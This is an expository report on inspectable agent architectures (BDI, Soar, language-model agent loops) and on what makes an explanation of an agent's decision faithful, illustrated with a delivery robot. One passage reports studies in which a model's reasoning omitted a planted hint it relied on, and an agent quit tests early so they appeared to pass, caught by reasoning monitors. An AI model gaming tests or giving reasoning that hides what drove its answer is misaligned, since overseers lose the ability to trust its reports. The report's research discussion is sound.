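# Inspectable agent architectures and the explanation of artificial decisions to researchers

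## Agents whose reasoning can be read

An agent, in computer science, is a program that senses an environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The environment may be a building, a simulated battlefield or a folder of source code. The agent's architecture is the fixed part of its design: its memories, the processes that read and write them, and the order in which those processes run. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describe one of the simplest architectures, in which the agent observes the world, updates its internal model, decides what to achieve next, finds a plan for achieving it, executes the plan and starts again.

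In some architectures, a person can read the agent's memories. These contain entries that amount to "the lift works" or "deliver the parcel", and rules such as "if the lift works, take it". A structure is inspectable when a person can read it directly and the agent uses it to decide. Researchers can examine these structures when asking why the agent did one thing and not another. A neural network gives them much less to examine, since its decisions come from a very large collection of numbers that mean little individually.

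MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, answered a doctor's "why?" by displaying the if-then rules it was applying. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) dates the recognised need for explainable AI to that era. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) reports that when one group building simulated fighter pilots replaced the FORTRAN rules that modelled pilot reasoning with explicit plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. Debrief, another program of the 1990s, answered questions about a simulated pilot's decisions after the flight. From about 2010, researchers working on agents with explicit beliefs and goals paid more attention to explanation. Harbers and colleagues, for instance, logged an agent's past mental states and actions and used an algorithm to select the beliefs and goals worth mentioning. The agents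 most people use in 2026 instead call a large language model repeatedly. They produce far more readable text than earlier agents did, but it is much less clear how that text relates to their decisions.

One errand is enough to compare the designs. A delivery robot in an office building's lobby has a parcel for a room on the third floor. It can take the lift or drive up a ramp, which is slower and drains the battery.

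### The belief-desire-intention loop

A BDI agent is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In software, according to Rao and Georgeff, a belief can be as simple as a variable, or it can be a database or a set of logical expressions, provided that it represents the likely state of the world and the system updates it after sensing.

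De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, break the loop into four steps. The interpreter, which is the fixed program that runs the agent, collects new events, including new goals. It updates the beliefs from the sensors. It looks in a library of plan-rules for a plan that suits the event, and adds that plan to the agent's intentions. Then it executes one step of one intention and goes round again. (Rao and Georgeff's original interpreter has a separate deliberation step, which selects the options to adopt.) For the parcel, the library might hold two plan-rules:

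```
deliver(parcel) : lift_working      <- go_to_lift; ride_to(3); hand_over
deliver(parcel) : battery_over_half <- drive_up_ramp; hand_over
```

The goal that triggers the rule comes before the colon. The context condition, which is what the agent must believe for the plan to be appropriate, comes between the colon and the arrow, and the plan comes after the arrow. A step in a plan can be another goal with its own plan-rules, so a real library branches into a goal-plan tree.

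If the robot believes that the lift works and that the battery is over half full, both rules apply. De Silva and colleagues report that many BDI languages choose among applicable plan-rules arbitrarily or by their order in the program, so the robot may take the lift only because the programmer wrote that rule first. Researchers can inspect every belief, goal and plan, but none of them is a reason for preferring the lift. "Because it is faster" would be a plausible explanation, but a made-up one. Some languages let the programmer add higher-level rules that choose among the applicable plans, for example by past success rate, and researchers can then read the preference in those rules.

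Missing beliefs can also make a decision hard to explain. Many BDI languages store only positive facts and treat whatever is absent as false, so the robot will avoid the lift in the same way whether its sensor found the lift broken or it never checked. Jason, one of these languages, allows explicit negative beliefs and notes on where a belief came from and when the agent acquired it, and a researcher would want both. The robot may also have set out for the lift, failed, and fallen back on the ramp, because many interpreters try another applicable rule when a plan fails. The robot's beliefs at the time of the question will not show whether this happened, so the researcher also needs a trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent perceived, inferred, chose and did.

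Sometimes the explanation for a decision is in the agent's architecture, not in its beliefs or goals. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one agent computes the landing order. It commits to that order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. An agent following classical decision theory would recalculate the whole sequence after every change in the wind. The commitment rule therefore explains why the order stayed the same when the wind shifted.

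### Soar's decision cycle

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is a cognitive architecture, an agent architecture that its builders also offer as a theory of how minds work. ACT-R, the other long-lived cognitive architecture, focuses more on modelling people. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how Soar's behaviour comes from the interaction of two memories. Working memory holds the current situation, including percepts, goals and intermediate results. Procedural memory holds production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory.

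In the earlier example of the robot in the lobby, perception adds "lift working" and "battery 60%" to working memory. A rule fires and adds "enough charge for the ramp". Two more rules propose operators, Soar's units of action, adding the candidates take-lift and take-ramp to working memory. Other rules evaluate the candidates by creating preferences, such as "take-lift is better than take-ramp". All these rules fire in parallel, and each contributes knowledge to the choice between operators, whereas in an older rule-based system the rules would compete and only one would fire per cycle. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure goes through the preferences and selects an operator, and a last group of rules applies it.

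Soar therefore has a place for what the BDI robot lacked, a stated reason for choosing the lift over the ramp. If the programmer supplied no such preference, the tie produces an impasse instead of being settled by the order of the rules. The impasse opens a substate (called a subgoal in older papers), a subordinate workspace where the agent can reason about the tie using the same machinery. There the robot might simulate both trips, find that the lift gets it there sooner, and create the missing preference, which ends the impasse and lets selection proceed. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent cannot apply the selected operator straight away. Taking the lift is an operator of this last kind, so a further substate has to break it down into steps such as driving to the door and pressing the button.

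A person can read Soar's rules, working memory and symbolic preferences, but Soar discards some of the reasoning behind its decisions. When an impasse ends, it deletes the substate and everything in it except the results. Its episodic memory stores a snapshot after every decision, but only of the top-level state, so the comparison of the two trips is not recorded there. A learning mechanism called chunking traces back through the rules that led to the result and compiles them into a new rule. On the next errand, the robot prefers the lift at once, without comparing the trips. A researcher can read the new rule and see the preference, but cannot see where it came from without a trace from the day the robot learned it.

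Numeric preferences are harder to interpret. Soar can learn from reward how much to expect from each operator, and it uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't settle the choice. Suppose the lift has a value of 0.81 and the ramp 0.74. Anyone can read these values, but each one summarizes many past trips, so a reader can't tell whether the ramp scored lower because of the time, the battery or one bad afternoon. Soar's spatial-visual system, which handles imagery, is also partly non-symbolic, so a person can't read all of it as rules and facts.

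### The language-model agent's loop

The loop of a language-model agent is simpler than either of these, because the model makes nearly all the decisions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message.

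For the robot, the list might contain tools named `check_lift` and `drive_to`. The model writes that the lift is quicker but may be out of order, requests `check_lift`, receives "in service", and requests `drive_to` with the lift as the destination. This sequence looks a lot like the BDI version, but the BDI interpreter tested a condition before it adopted the plan, and anyone can look that condition up. Here, the only step between "in service" and the next tool call is a pass through a neural network.

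The prompts, tool calls and results are readable in principle. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole of the previous one, so the latest prompt also serves as a trace. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The Codex client receives the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts, as a summary and an encrypted version. OpenAI's servers can decrypt the encrypted version, but outside researchers have to work from the summary.

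Newer designs may move some of the reasoning out of text altogether. In September 2026 Ammon News, in *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts*, carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", in which part of the reasoning happens in repeated internal passes that leave no words behind. The use of it in Astra is reportedly limited, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

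### Readable, used and understood

Three claims about an agent can each be true without the others: we can read its reasoning, the reasoning we read is why it acted, and we understand the agent. People easily move from the first claim to the second, and then to the third.

Codex has a tool that lets the model write down a task plan and an explanation. Researchers can read the plan, but nothing in the loop that Bolin describes obliges the next tool call to follow it. The plan is more text in the prompt, and it may or may not influence the model. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) grade how deeply modern systems implement mechanisms from older architectures. They give a stored record of an intention only a middling grade, D2, because the record does not by itself control anything. The next grade, D3, requires an explicit trigger that carries out the corresponding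 control action and changes the agent's state. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) sketches how a language-model agent might reach D3 by having its written plan constrain its actions. Once the system adopts a plan or a queue of tool calls, it proceeds through validated steps unless a defined event, such as new evidence or a violated precondition, forces it to reconsider.

Experiments can test whether a model's decision used what its reasoning text mentions, and the results so far are mixed. Naru News (2026), in *An AI's "thinking" text*, recounts a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match the hint, its reasoning text mentioned the hint only about one time in four. In OpenAI research from the same year, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions detected 60% of cases in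 which the agent quit tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning detected 95%. Both models are old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The two results are compatible because reasoning text can omit most of what mattered in one setting and still reveal cheating in another.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) regards it as relatively clear that language models do not have beliefs or desires in the human sense, yet recommends the BDI scheme for structuring agents built on them. That seems right, but labelling a text file "beliefs" does not show that the agent consults it.

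Understanding depends on the reader as much as on the agent. Every part of a Soar agent with thousands of rules can be inspected, but the agent may still be too complex for anyone to follow one decision through it. An explanation can also be easy to follow but have little to do with the decision. Sado and colleagues note that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, need not follow the reasoning that led to it. They also cite Hase and Bansal, who measured how well explanations helped people predict what a system would do next and found that people's ratings of the explanations did not reliably indicate which ones helped.

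### Who is asking

Sado and colleagues describe much of the research on explaining goal-driven agents as a matter of justifying behaviour to a lay user, who needs a workable picture of what the robot can and cannot do. For example, a person on the third floor waiting for a robot to deliver a parcel wants to know where the parcel is, and perhaps why it is late. For that person, "The lift was out of order" is enough of an explanation.

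An operator supervising a dozen robots has to decide whether to step in. It helps to know each robot's current goal, its plan, the reasoning behind the plan and its projected future states. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, one of the designs Sado and colleagues review, puts all of these on the operator's screen. An explanation of a past decision would normally leave out the projected states.

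*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two views of agents. In engineering, an agent is a tool for routine tasks, while in cognitive science it is a way to implement a model of thinking and experiment on it. A researcher who takes the second view may not care whether the robot delivers the parcel, but wants to know why it took the ramp. The cause could be a belief, a preference, a fallback after a failed plan or the order of two lines in a file. The researcher also wants to know whether the robot would still have taken the ramp with the battery at 40%, and whether the same cause will operate tomorrow in a different building. A developer hunting for a bug asks much the same questions. The explanation "The lift was out of order" may be true and still not help either of them if the robot never checked the lift.

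## What counts as an adequate explanation for a researcher

Put the delivery robot in a building where the only alternative to the lift is a long corridor with a ramp at the far end. One morning it takes the corridor, and a researcher asks why. Its software contains the following:

```
belief store     lift_broken = true    (from the maintenance feed, 08:10)
route planner    map = floorplan_v1    (shows the corridor but no lift)
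explanation      "I took the corridor because I believe the lift is broken."
```

The explanation that the robot took the corridor because it believed the lift was out of order is false. Anyone can read that belief, and it is probably true, but the planner does not use it. The planner searches a floor plan that a developer drew before the building had a lift, so the robot would have taken the corridor even if the lift had been working, and it will keep doing so after the repair.

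A better-built robot has a planner that looks up `lift_broken` and leaves the lift out of its search when the entry is true. This robot and the old-map robot have the same entry in their belief stores, take the same corridor and print the same sentence. Someone who sees only the sentence and the belief store can't tell which robot they came from, so a researcher needs more than a plausible explanation built from readable parts.

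### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The robot's sentence sounds right because people often explain one another this way. Knobe and Malle note that people most often explain something done on purpose by giving reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and valuings that the person acted on. *F.EX* (Malle, 2000), a manual for sorting everyday explanations into types, separates these with simple tests. A desire can be fulfilled, a belief can be true or false, and a valuing, such as liking the music, can be neither. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) applies all three to BDI agents, where a valuing becomes a stated preference for one available option over another. The BDI robot in the lobby had no such preference when both of its plan-rules applied.

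Malle also sets conditions on what can count as a reason. The person must have been at least dimly aware of it when acting, and must have regarded it as reasonable grounds for the act. Eating too many cherries can cause a stomach ache, but it can't be anyone's reason for choosing to have one. Some true explanations of deliberate acts don't give reasons either. If Jarron gives in because he wants to end an argument, his good nature may explain that desire, but he did not think "I am good-natured, so I should give in". Malle classes Jarron's good nature as part of the causal history of his reasons.

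Awareness is a demanding requirement for a route planner. The obvious substitute is to require that the planner read the entry when it chose its route. By that standard, the lift-checking robot had a reason for avoiding the lift and the old-map robot did not.

Malle points out that speakers often drop the mental verb, as in "I applauded because the show was good," which presents a belief as a fact about the show. Researchers should keep the verb and write "the robot had an entry for a broken lift" rather than "the lift was broken." A failed sensor can produce that entry when the lift is working, in which case the sensor is what needs repair.

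Malle's manual classifies explanations from the speaker's point of view, without checking whether they are true. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey that draws on more than 250 social science publications, states that everyday talk of beliefs and desires describes how people believe they think. The survey has four main findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, and biases affect which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explaining is also a social exchange, in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes.

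These findings concern everyday explanation, and Miller mainly has ordinary users in mind, so not all of them suit a researcher. "It takes the corridor on 94% of mornings" is a poor answer to why it did so today, but a researcher still needs the figure to know whether today was typical. Miller also allows that a system meant to win people's trust might sometimes do better to give a less likely explanation that convinces them. In a system meant for researchers, that would be a defect even if the explanation convinced them.

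### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A lift engineer could easily justify the old-map robot's route because the route was good, even though the robot took it by luck.

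Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that a plausible story told afterwards is not acceptable when nobody can interpret the decision procedure itself. Langley requires genuine insight into why the agent acted, and therefore wants agents to decide in transparent ways, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. Most agents in use in 2026 would fail this standard unless experiments showed that their written reasoning tracks their decisions. The standard is also not quite sufficient, since every part of the old-map robot is transparent and its explanation is still wrong.

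The same gap affects *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for mental states and the links between them. It holds that one can reconstruct an agent's deliberation by tracing a belief to a desire, and the desire to an intention. But anyone could fill in such a chain for the old-map robot by saying that its belief about the lift supports its intention to use the corridor, even though no such step took place. The reconstruction is trustworthy only if the process that made the choice also recorded the links.

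Miller proposes that an agent could keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision making, purely for explanation, and that this model might only approximate the original. There are good practical reasons for this, because the code that makes a decision is rarely in a form that answers questions well. But it carries the same risk, since an agent with two models can act on one and explain itself from the other, as the old-map robot does. Miller also writes that an agent explaining its own decisions is certain of their causes and so need not infer them, but this is true only if the explaining program has access to whatever made the decision.

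Faithfulness comes in degrees. Suppose the lift-checking robot's planner also excludes the lift for any load over 20 kg, and the parcel weighs 25 kg. The explanation "Because I believe the lift is broken" is then true but incomplete, because it gives only one of the robot's two reasons for avoiding the lift. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly expect the robot to take the parcel in the lift once the lift was repaired.

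### Foils and counterfactuals

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why did you do this instead of that?" The "that" is called the foil, and questioners often leave it unsaid. In an example of Miller's, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

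For the lift-checking robot, each foil calls for a different answer, even though the robot did only one thing:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why the corridor instead of the lift? | The planner excluded the lift because `lift_broken` was true. |
| Why the corridor instead of waiting for the repair? | The parcel was due at ten. |
| Why the corridor today, when it took the lift yesterday? | The maintenance feed changed the entry at 08:10. |
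| Why did this robot take the corridor while its neighbour took the lift? | The neighbour had not received the update. |

The broken lift doesn't explain why the robot took the corridor instead of waiting, because a broken lift would also be a reason to wait. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work Miller reports, argues that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can omit the causes they share. Reading "why the corridor?" as "why the corridor instead of not the corridor?" loses this advantage, since a full answer would have to list all the causes. Miller complains that many systems accept contrastive questions but give two complete explanations, leaving the user to find the difference. This report later covers algorithms that find the difference from an agent's goals and plans.

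Van Bouwel and Weber, also in Miller's survey, hold that some why-questions have no foil. According to them, people ask these questions about a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and the answer is an unbroken chain of causes through time. Developers reading an agent for the first time may want this kind of explanation.

A foil is a different outcome. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, is a different cause: what would have happened had the belief been absent? Miller gives an informal version of a definition by Halpern and Pearl that makes this precise. A set of conditions is an actual cause of an event if it passes three tests:

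1. The conditions and the event both occurred.
2. With some other values for those conditions, the event would not have occurred.
3. The set contains nothing superfluous.

Both robots believed the lift was broken and took the corridor, so the belief passes the first test for both. Only the lift-checking robot's belief passes the second, because changing `lift_broken` to false makes that robot take the lift, while the old-map robot still takes the corridor. The third test rules out the explanation "the lift was broken and the parcel was blue".

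Changing one condition can mislead when another condition would lead to the same decision. With the 25 kg parcel, setting `lift_broken` to false does not change the decision, even though the planner read that entry and acted on it. Halpern and Pearl's full definition handles many such cases by letting the analyst hold other variables at chosen values. Here, the analyst would make the parcel light and then set `lift_broken` to false.

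A researcher also has a practical reason to want counterfactual support, which is that an explanation should help with cases that have not happened yet. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, suggest measuring how well people can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations after questioning it, alongside ratings of clarity and trust. People who had talked to the old-map robot would predict that it would use the lift once an engineer fixed it. They would be wrong the next morning, and an experimenter could record the error.

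### Level and selection

The question "Why did it turn left?" has several true answers for the lift-checking robot: the left motor slowed, the planner returned a path through the corridor, the robot had a parcel to deliver and a record of a broken lift, and the developers wanted a robot that keeps to its delivery times. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) orders such answers in a "ladder of intentions", from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom. Each level supplies the causes of the one below. Miller advises adopting some scheme of levels and being clear about which level an explanation addresses.

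The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between "why" meaning "what for?", which is answered with a purpose, and "why" meaning "how come?", which is answered with a process. Ball bearings are round because someone designed them to roll, while planets are round only because of physics. The lift-checking robot avoids the lift so that it doesn't get stuck with a parcel. The old-map robot avoids the lift for no purpose, so the right kind of explanation is that its map has no lift. An explanation program that can only produce purposes will always explain the old-map robot incorrectly.

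Even at any one level, there are too many causes to list. Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a road death, which the doctor blames on haemorrhage, the barrister on a negligent driver, the carriage-builder on a bad brake and the town planner on tall shrubs at the turning. All four may be right, and which cause to give depends on who is asking and what they could change.

The psychologist Denis Hilton distinguishes two reasons for leaving a possible cause out of an explanation. An explainer *discounts* a candidate after deciding that it probably wasn't a cause in this case, and *backgrounds* one that was a cause but doesn't help answer the question. The lift-checking robot needed a charged battery to get anywhere, so the battery belongs in the background when the foil is the lift. A researcher should be able to recover the backgrounded causes on request and see that the robot checked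 the discounted ones.

Blame also affects which causes people ordinarily choose to explain an event. In an experiment Miller describes, Samland and Waldmann told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each took one pen, and the pens ran out. Participants rated the professor's contribution more than three times as strong as the assistant's. Someone explaining the old-map robot might likewise settle on the developer who broke the rule about updating maps, without asking why the explanation program never checked the planner.

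### What an explaining agent has to record

Langley and colleagues turn these demands into a specification. They have in mind an agent that receives instructions, plans, acts for a long time with little contact, and then answers questions in a debriefing. It needs four abilities:

- explaining the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected of each;
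- reporting what it did, at more than one level of detail, and how its actions relate to its inferences, goals and plans;
- explaining how events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- communicating all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

The agent needs three components to support these abilities. The first is a way to represent choices and the criteria for them, as well as states and actions. The second is an episodic memory of the options the agent considered, their values and its reasons for choosing among them. The third is a way to find the relevant part of that memory and put it into words.

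The requirement to record alternatives distinguishes the old-map robot from one that checks the lift. An accurate list of the routes the old-map robot considered would contain only the corridor, whereas a lift-checking planner's list would also show the lift as excluded, with the entry that excluded it. Explaining the old-map robot's choice with "because the lift is broken" would therefore contradict the record. This works only if the planner itself writes the list as it searches. Soar's episodic memory would not be enough, because it loses the comparison that settled a tie.

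In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements. The closest systems, including those from 1990s work on debriefing simulated pilots, could answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, but they followed supplied knowledge and did not build their own plans. Langley later added that these systems didn't state why one activity was preferable to another.

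Langley's 2019 paper extends the specification to social rules. In its example, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, then explains that saving a life came before traffic law. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, normative agency if it follows society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it follows the norms and explains its activities in terms of them. The word "justified" is easily confused with Miller's "justification", which need not describe how the system decided. Suppose people in the building expect robots to leave the lift free at lunchtime. A robot that takes the corridor at noon and cites this custom shows justified agency only if the custom affected its choice of route.

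Langley conjectures that the first two abilities together will produce the third with no further machinery, since a norm can go into the planner as one more goal or value. Langley proposes testing this by building each extension separately, merging them, and seeing whether the combined agent gives acceptable answers about norms.

### Calling a data structure a belief

All of this assumes that `lift_broken` deserves the name "belief". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to names such as "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND" for pieces of program. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands without showing it, and may be the first person misled by the name. McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still make the case that it understands. Mitchell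 (2021) quotes this proposal at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. An essay on the website Read the Sequences suggests a similar exercise, in which you scramble the names in a program and ask someone else what they refer to.

The objection applies especially to explanations, because they print the operators' names. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of systems that keep records of their own processing, observes that Soar logs the operators it applies, and that any match between an operator's name and a human concept is incidental. If a programmer replaced "take-lift" with an arbitrary string throughout a Soar program, the robot would behave as before, because the program never uses the English meaning of the name, but explanations containing it would become gibberish.

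The best reply is to accept McDermott's test and apply it. If we rename `lift_broken` to `G0034` in the lift-checking robot and give the code to a stranger, they will find that G0034 becomes true when the maintenance feed reports a fault and false after a repair, and that the planner drops every route through the lift while G0034 is true. From this they can work out roughly what G0034 stands for. In the old-map robot, they will find the same inputs, but the only program that ever reads G0034 is the one that prints explanations, so there it is just a label used in sentences. An entry counts as a belief because of its causes and effects.

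In philosophy this is functionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its role in a larger system. The paper concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. The reply to McDermott needs only the much weaker claim that, in this decision, this entry played the part of a belief's role that the explanation mentions.

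How much of a belief's role an internal state must play to be called a belief remains an open question. A person who believes the lift is broken will also avoid it on the way down, warn a colleague and be surprised to see someone step out of it. Mitchell similarly says that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to use that knowledge in different contexts. If the lift-checking robot consults `lift_broken` only on the way up, "it believes the lift is broken" explains the trip up but misleads researchers about the trip down. It would be safer to write "the planner excluded the lift because an entry marked it broken".

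### Reasons and mechanisms

Someone could accept all this and still object that reasons are the wrong sort of thing to explain a machine, because they show why an action is sensible but not what mechanism produced it. On this view, once a researcher knows which instructions ran, talking about beliefs and goals only restates the explanation in more comforting terms.

The standard answer draws on Dennett's account of three stances for predicting how a thing will behave. We take the physical stance when we predict from its matter and the laws of physics, the design stance when we assume it works as its makers intended, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the intentional stance predicts the robot's behaviour across many situations, it captures a real pattern that is hard to see in the machine code. For example, two robots with different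 processors and programming languages can share the disposition to avoid lifts they have marked as broken, but a list of each robot's instructions would not show this similarity.

This is a persuasive defence of reasons in general, but it does not do enough to explain a particular decision. The two robots look identical from the intentional stance until someone repairs the lift. Taking this stance also means assuming that the agent acts sensibly, so it helps little with foolish decisions, which are often the ones a developer needs to explain. The fact that intentional descriptions come naturally does not prove much either. In Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, people described two triangles and a circle moving around a screen as having intentions and emotions.

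A method that Montese describes, intention-aware policy graphs, puts numbers on intentions inferred from outside, and shows another limit. The analyst watches an agent and estimates how likely it is to take action *a* in state *s* and arrive in state *s′*:

P(*s′*, *a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The analyst then proposes a desire, defined as a particular action in a particular region of states. The agent's intention to fulfil it from its current state is the total probability of all the paths that end in that action in that region. The first factor in the formula reflects the agent's choices and the second reflects how the world responds, so a high intention can mean either that the agent is strongly inclined towards something or that it is easy to reach, as Montese acknowledges. The proposed correction is to compare the intention with the highest value the agent could attain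 if it could choose every action. Even so, the old-map robot would score highly if the analyst proposed a desire to use the corridor while the lift is out of order.

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not for that reason. The old-map robot fits this description. Davidson argued that such cases lack a causal link between the reason and the action. With inspectable agents, researchers can often test for that link by checking whether the planner read the entry and whether a different value would have changed the route. If both are true, the reason is part of the mechanism, described at a level that people can use. Montese doubts that this will always be possible once language models become components of agents, and asks how reliable explanations of such agents can be.

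### When the criteria conflict

The most obvious conflict is between completeness and brevity. Langley wants an answer to include no more detail than it needs to convey the reasons, but a researcher looking for a fault can't know in advance which details matter. It is sensible to keep the record complete and the answers short. Langley and colleagues suggest organising the record hierarchically, so that a reader can start with "the lift was unavailable" and then move on to the entry, its time stamp and the planner's list of routes. That settles how to present the explanation, but someone still has to choose the first line, and many readers will read no further.

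Putting an explanation in familiar language can also make it less faithful. Langley and colleagues require answers in terms that people understand, but they don't require the agent to store things in that form, so explaining a decision always involves a translation that can introduce errors. If a planner weighs forty numerical costs, "it preferred the quicker route" may be the best available explanation and still be wrong in a case where a cost other than travel time decided the choice.

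General explanations can also mislead. In a study Miller reports, Williams and colleagues asked some people to explain the categories they were learning and others to think aloud. Those who explained did better on items that fitted the pattern and worse on exceptions. Lombrozo and Gwynne argue that people generalise more readily from explanations by function than from explanations by mechanism. Readers will therefore apply "it avoids broken lifts" to more new cases than "its map has no lift", and for the old-map robot their predictions in those cases will be wrong.

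When the criteria can't all be met, faithfulness should come first, because a false explanation can satisfy most of the others. The old-map robot's sentence is brief, answers the question about the lift, is easy for anyone to follow and gives a single cause. But it proves unfaithful when someone changes the belief and the robot still goes down the corridor.

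## Deriving explanations from an agent's goals and plans

A BDI agent acts by working down from its goals through plans and conditions that a programmer wrote. Another program can start from one of the agent's actions and work back up, collecting the goals the action served, the conditions that allowed it and the options the agent passed over. Harbers and colleagues did this with fixed patterns, such as the goal plus the beliefs that enabled the action. Winikoff and colleagues replaced the patterns with a general algorithm that returns beliefs, desires and valuings, which are Malle's three kinds of reason. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the algorithm to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?"

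### The goal-plan tree

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, an abstraction that fits a wide range of BDI languages. The leaves of the tree are actions. An action can have a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Every other node is a goal with one or more children, and a child can carry a condition that must hold before the agent may choose it. Each goal has one of five types, which determines what the agent does with the children:

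| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| `all` | Carries out every child, in any order |
| `seq` | Carries out every child, in the order given |
| `one` | Picks one child whose condition holds |
| `sone` | Goes through the children in order and picks the first whose condition holds |
| `xone` | Picks the only child it can, because no two of the conditions ever hold together |

In Winikoff's running example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, from a machine that needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, another colleague, has a pod machine in her office that makes decent coffee, but the agent can use it only when she is in. The shop sells good coffee at a price. The tree looks like this, with conditions after "if" and goal types on the right:

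```
getCoffee                                      one
|- getKitchenCoffee   if staffCardAvailable    seq
|  |- getStaffCard                             one
|  |  |- getOwnCard      if ownCard
|  |  |- getOthersCard   if colleagueAvailable
|  |- goto(kitchen)
|  |- getCoffee(kitchen)
|- getOfficeCoffee    if AnnInOffice           seq
|  |- goto(office)
|  |- getPod
|  |- getCoffee(office)
|- getShopCoffee      if haveMoney             seq
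   |- goto(shop)
   |- pay(shop)
   |- getCoffee(shop)
```

### Collecting the factors

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm returns a set of explanatory factors, each a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V).

The desire rule collects the goals above the action, except those of type `one`, `sone` and `xone`. It omits these choice goals because the option the agent picked is always more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". Three goals lie above `getOwnCard`, but two are choice goals, so the rule returns only D: getKitchenCoffee.

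Beliefs come from three rules. The precondition rule collects the preconditions of the action and of every action before it in the trace, since the agent could not have acted without them. It drops any precondition that an earlier step in the plan was certain to bring about. Here it returns B: ownCard. The condition rule collects the conditions on the action and on the goals above it, so it returns B: ownCard again, along with B: staffCardAvailable. The rejected-option rule collects the conditions that failed at each choice above the action. Ann was out, so it returns B: ¬AnnInOffice, where ¬ means "not". At a `sone` goal, this rule covers only the options that come before the chosen one. At an `xone` goal, it returns nothing, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the other options' conditions were false.

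The valuing rule covers options that the agent could have taken but didn't. At each `one` goal above the action, it adds a statement that the agent preferred the chosen option to every other option whose condition held. This gives `V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard` and `V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee`. A `sone` or `xone` goal never leaves the agent with more than one option, so it produces no valuings.

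The six factors are that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, believed a staff card was available, believed Ann was out, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred the kitchen to the shop.

The last action in the trace, `getCoffee(kitchen)`, shows why the precondition rule needs its filter. To use the machine, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen, but neither condition appears in the answer because the two earlier actions achieved them. The answer has five factors. They include the fact that the agent had its own card, because the first action depended on it, but not the agent's preference for its own card, because `getStaffCard` is not above this action.

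To compute these explanations, the algorithm needs both a list of the agent's actions and a record of which conditions held when the agent reached each choice, including the conditions of options it rejected. Each factor carries a time tag for the same reason, though Winikoff leaves the tags out of the example. In a language that treats missing beliefs as false, ¬AnnInOffice may mean only that the agent had no information about Ann.

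### Grounds for a preference, preparation and failure

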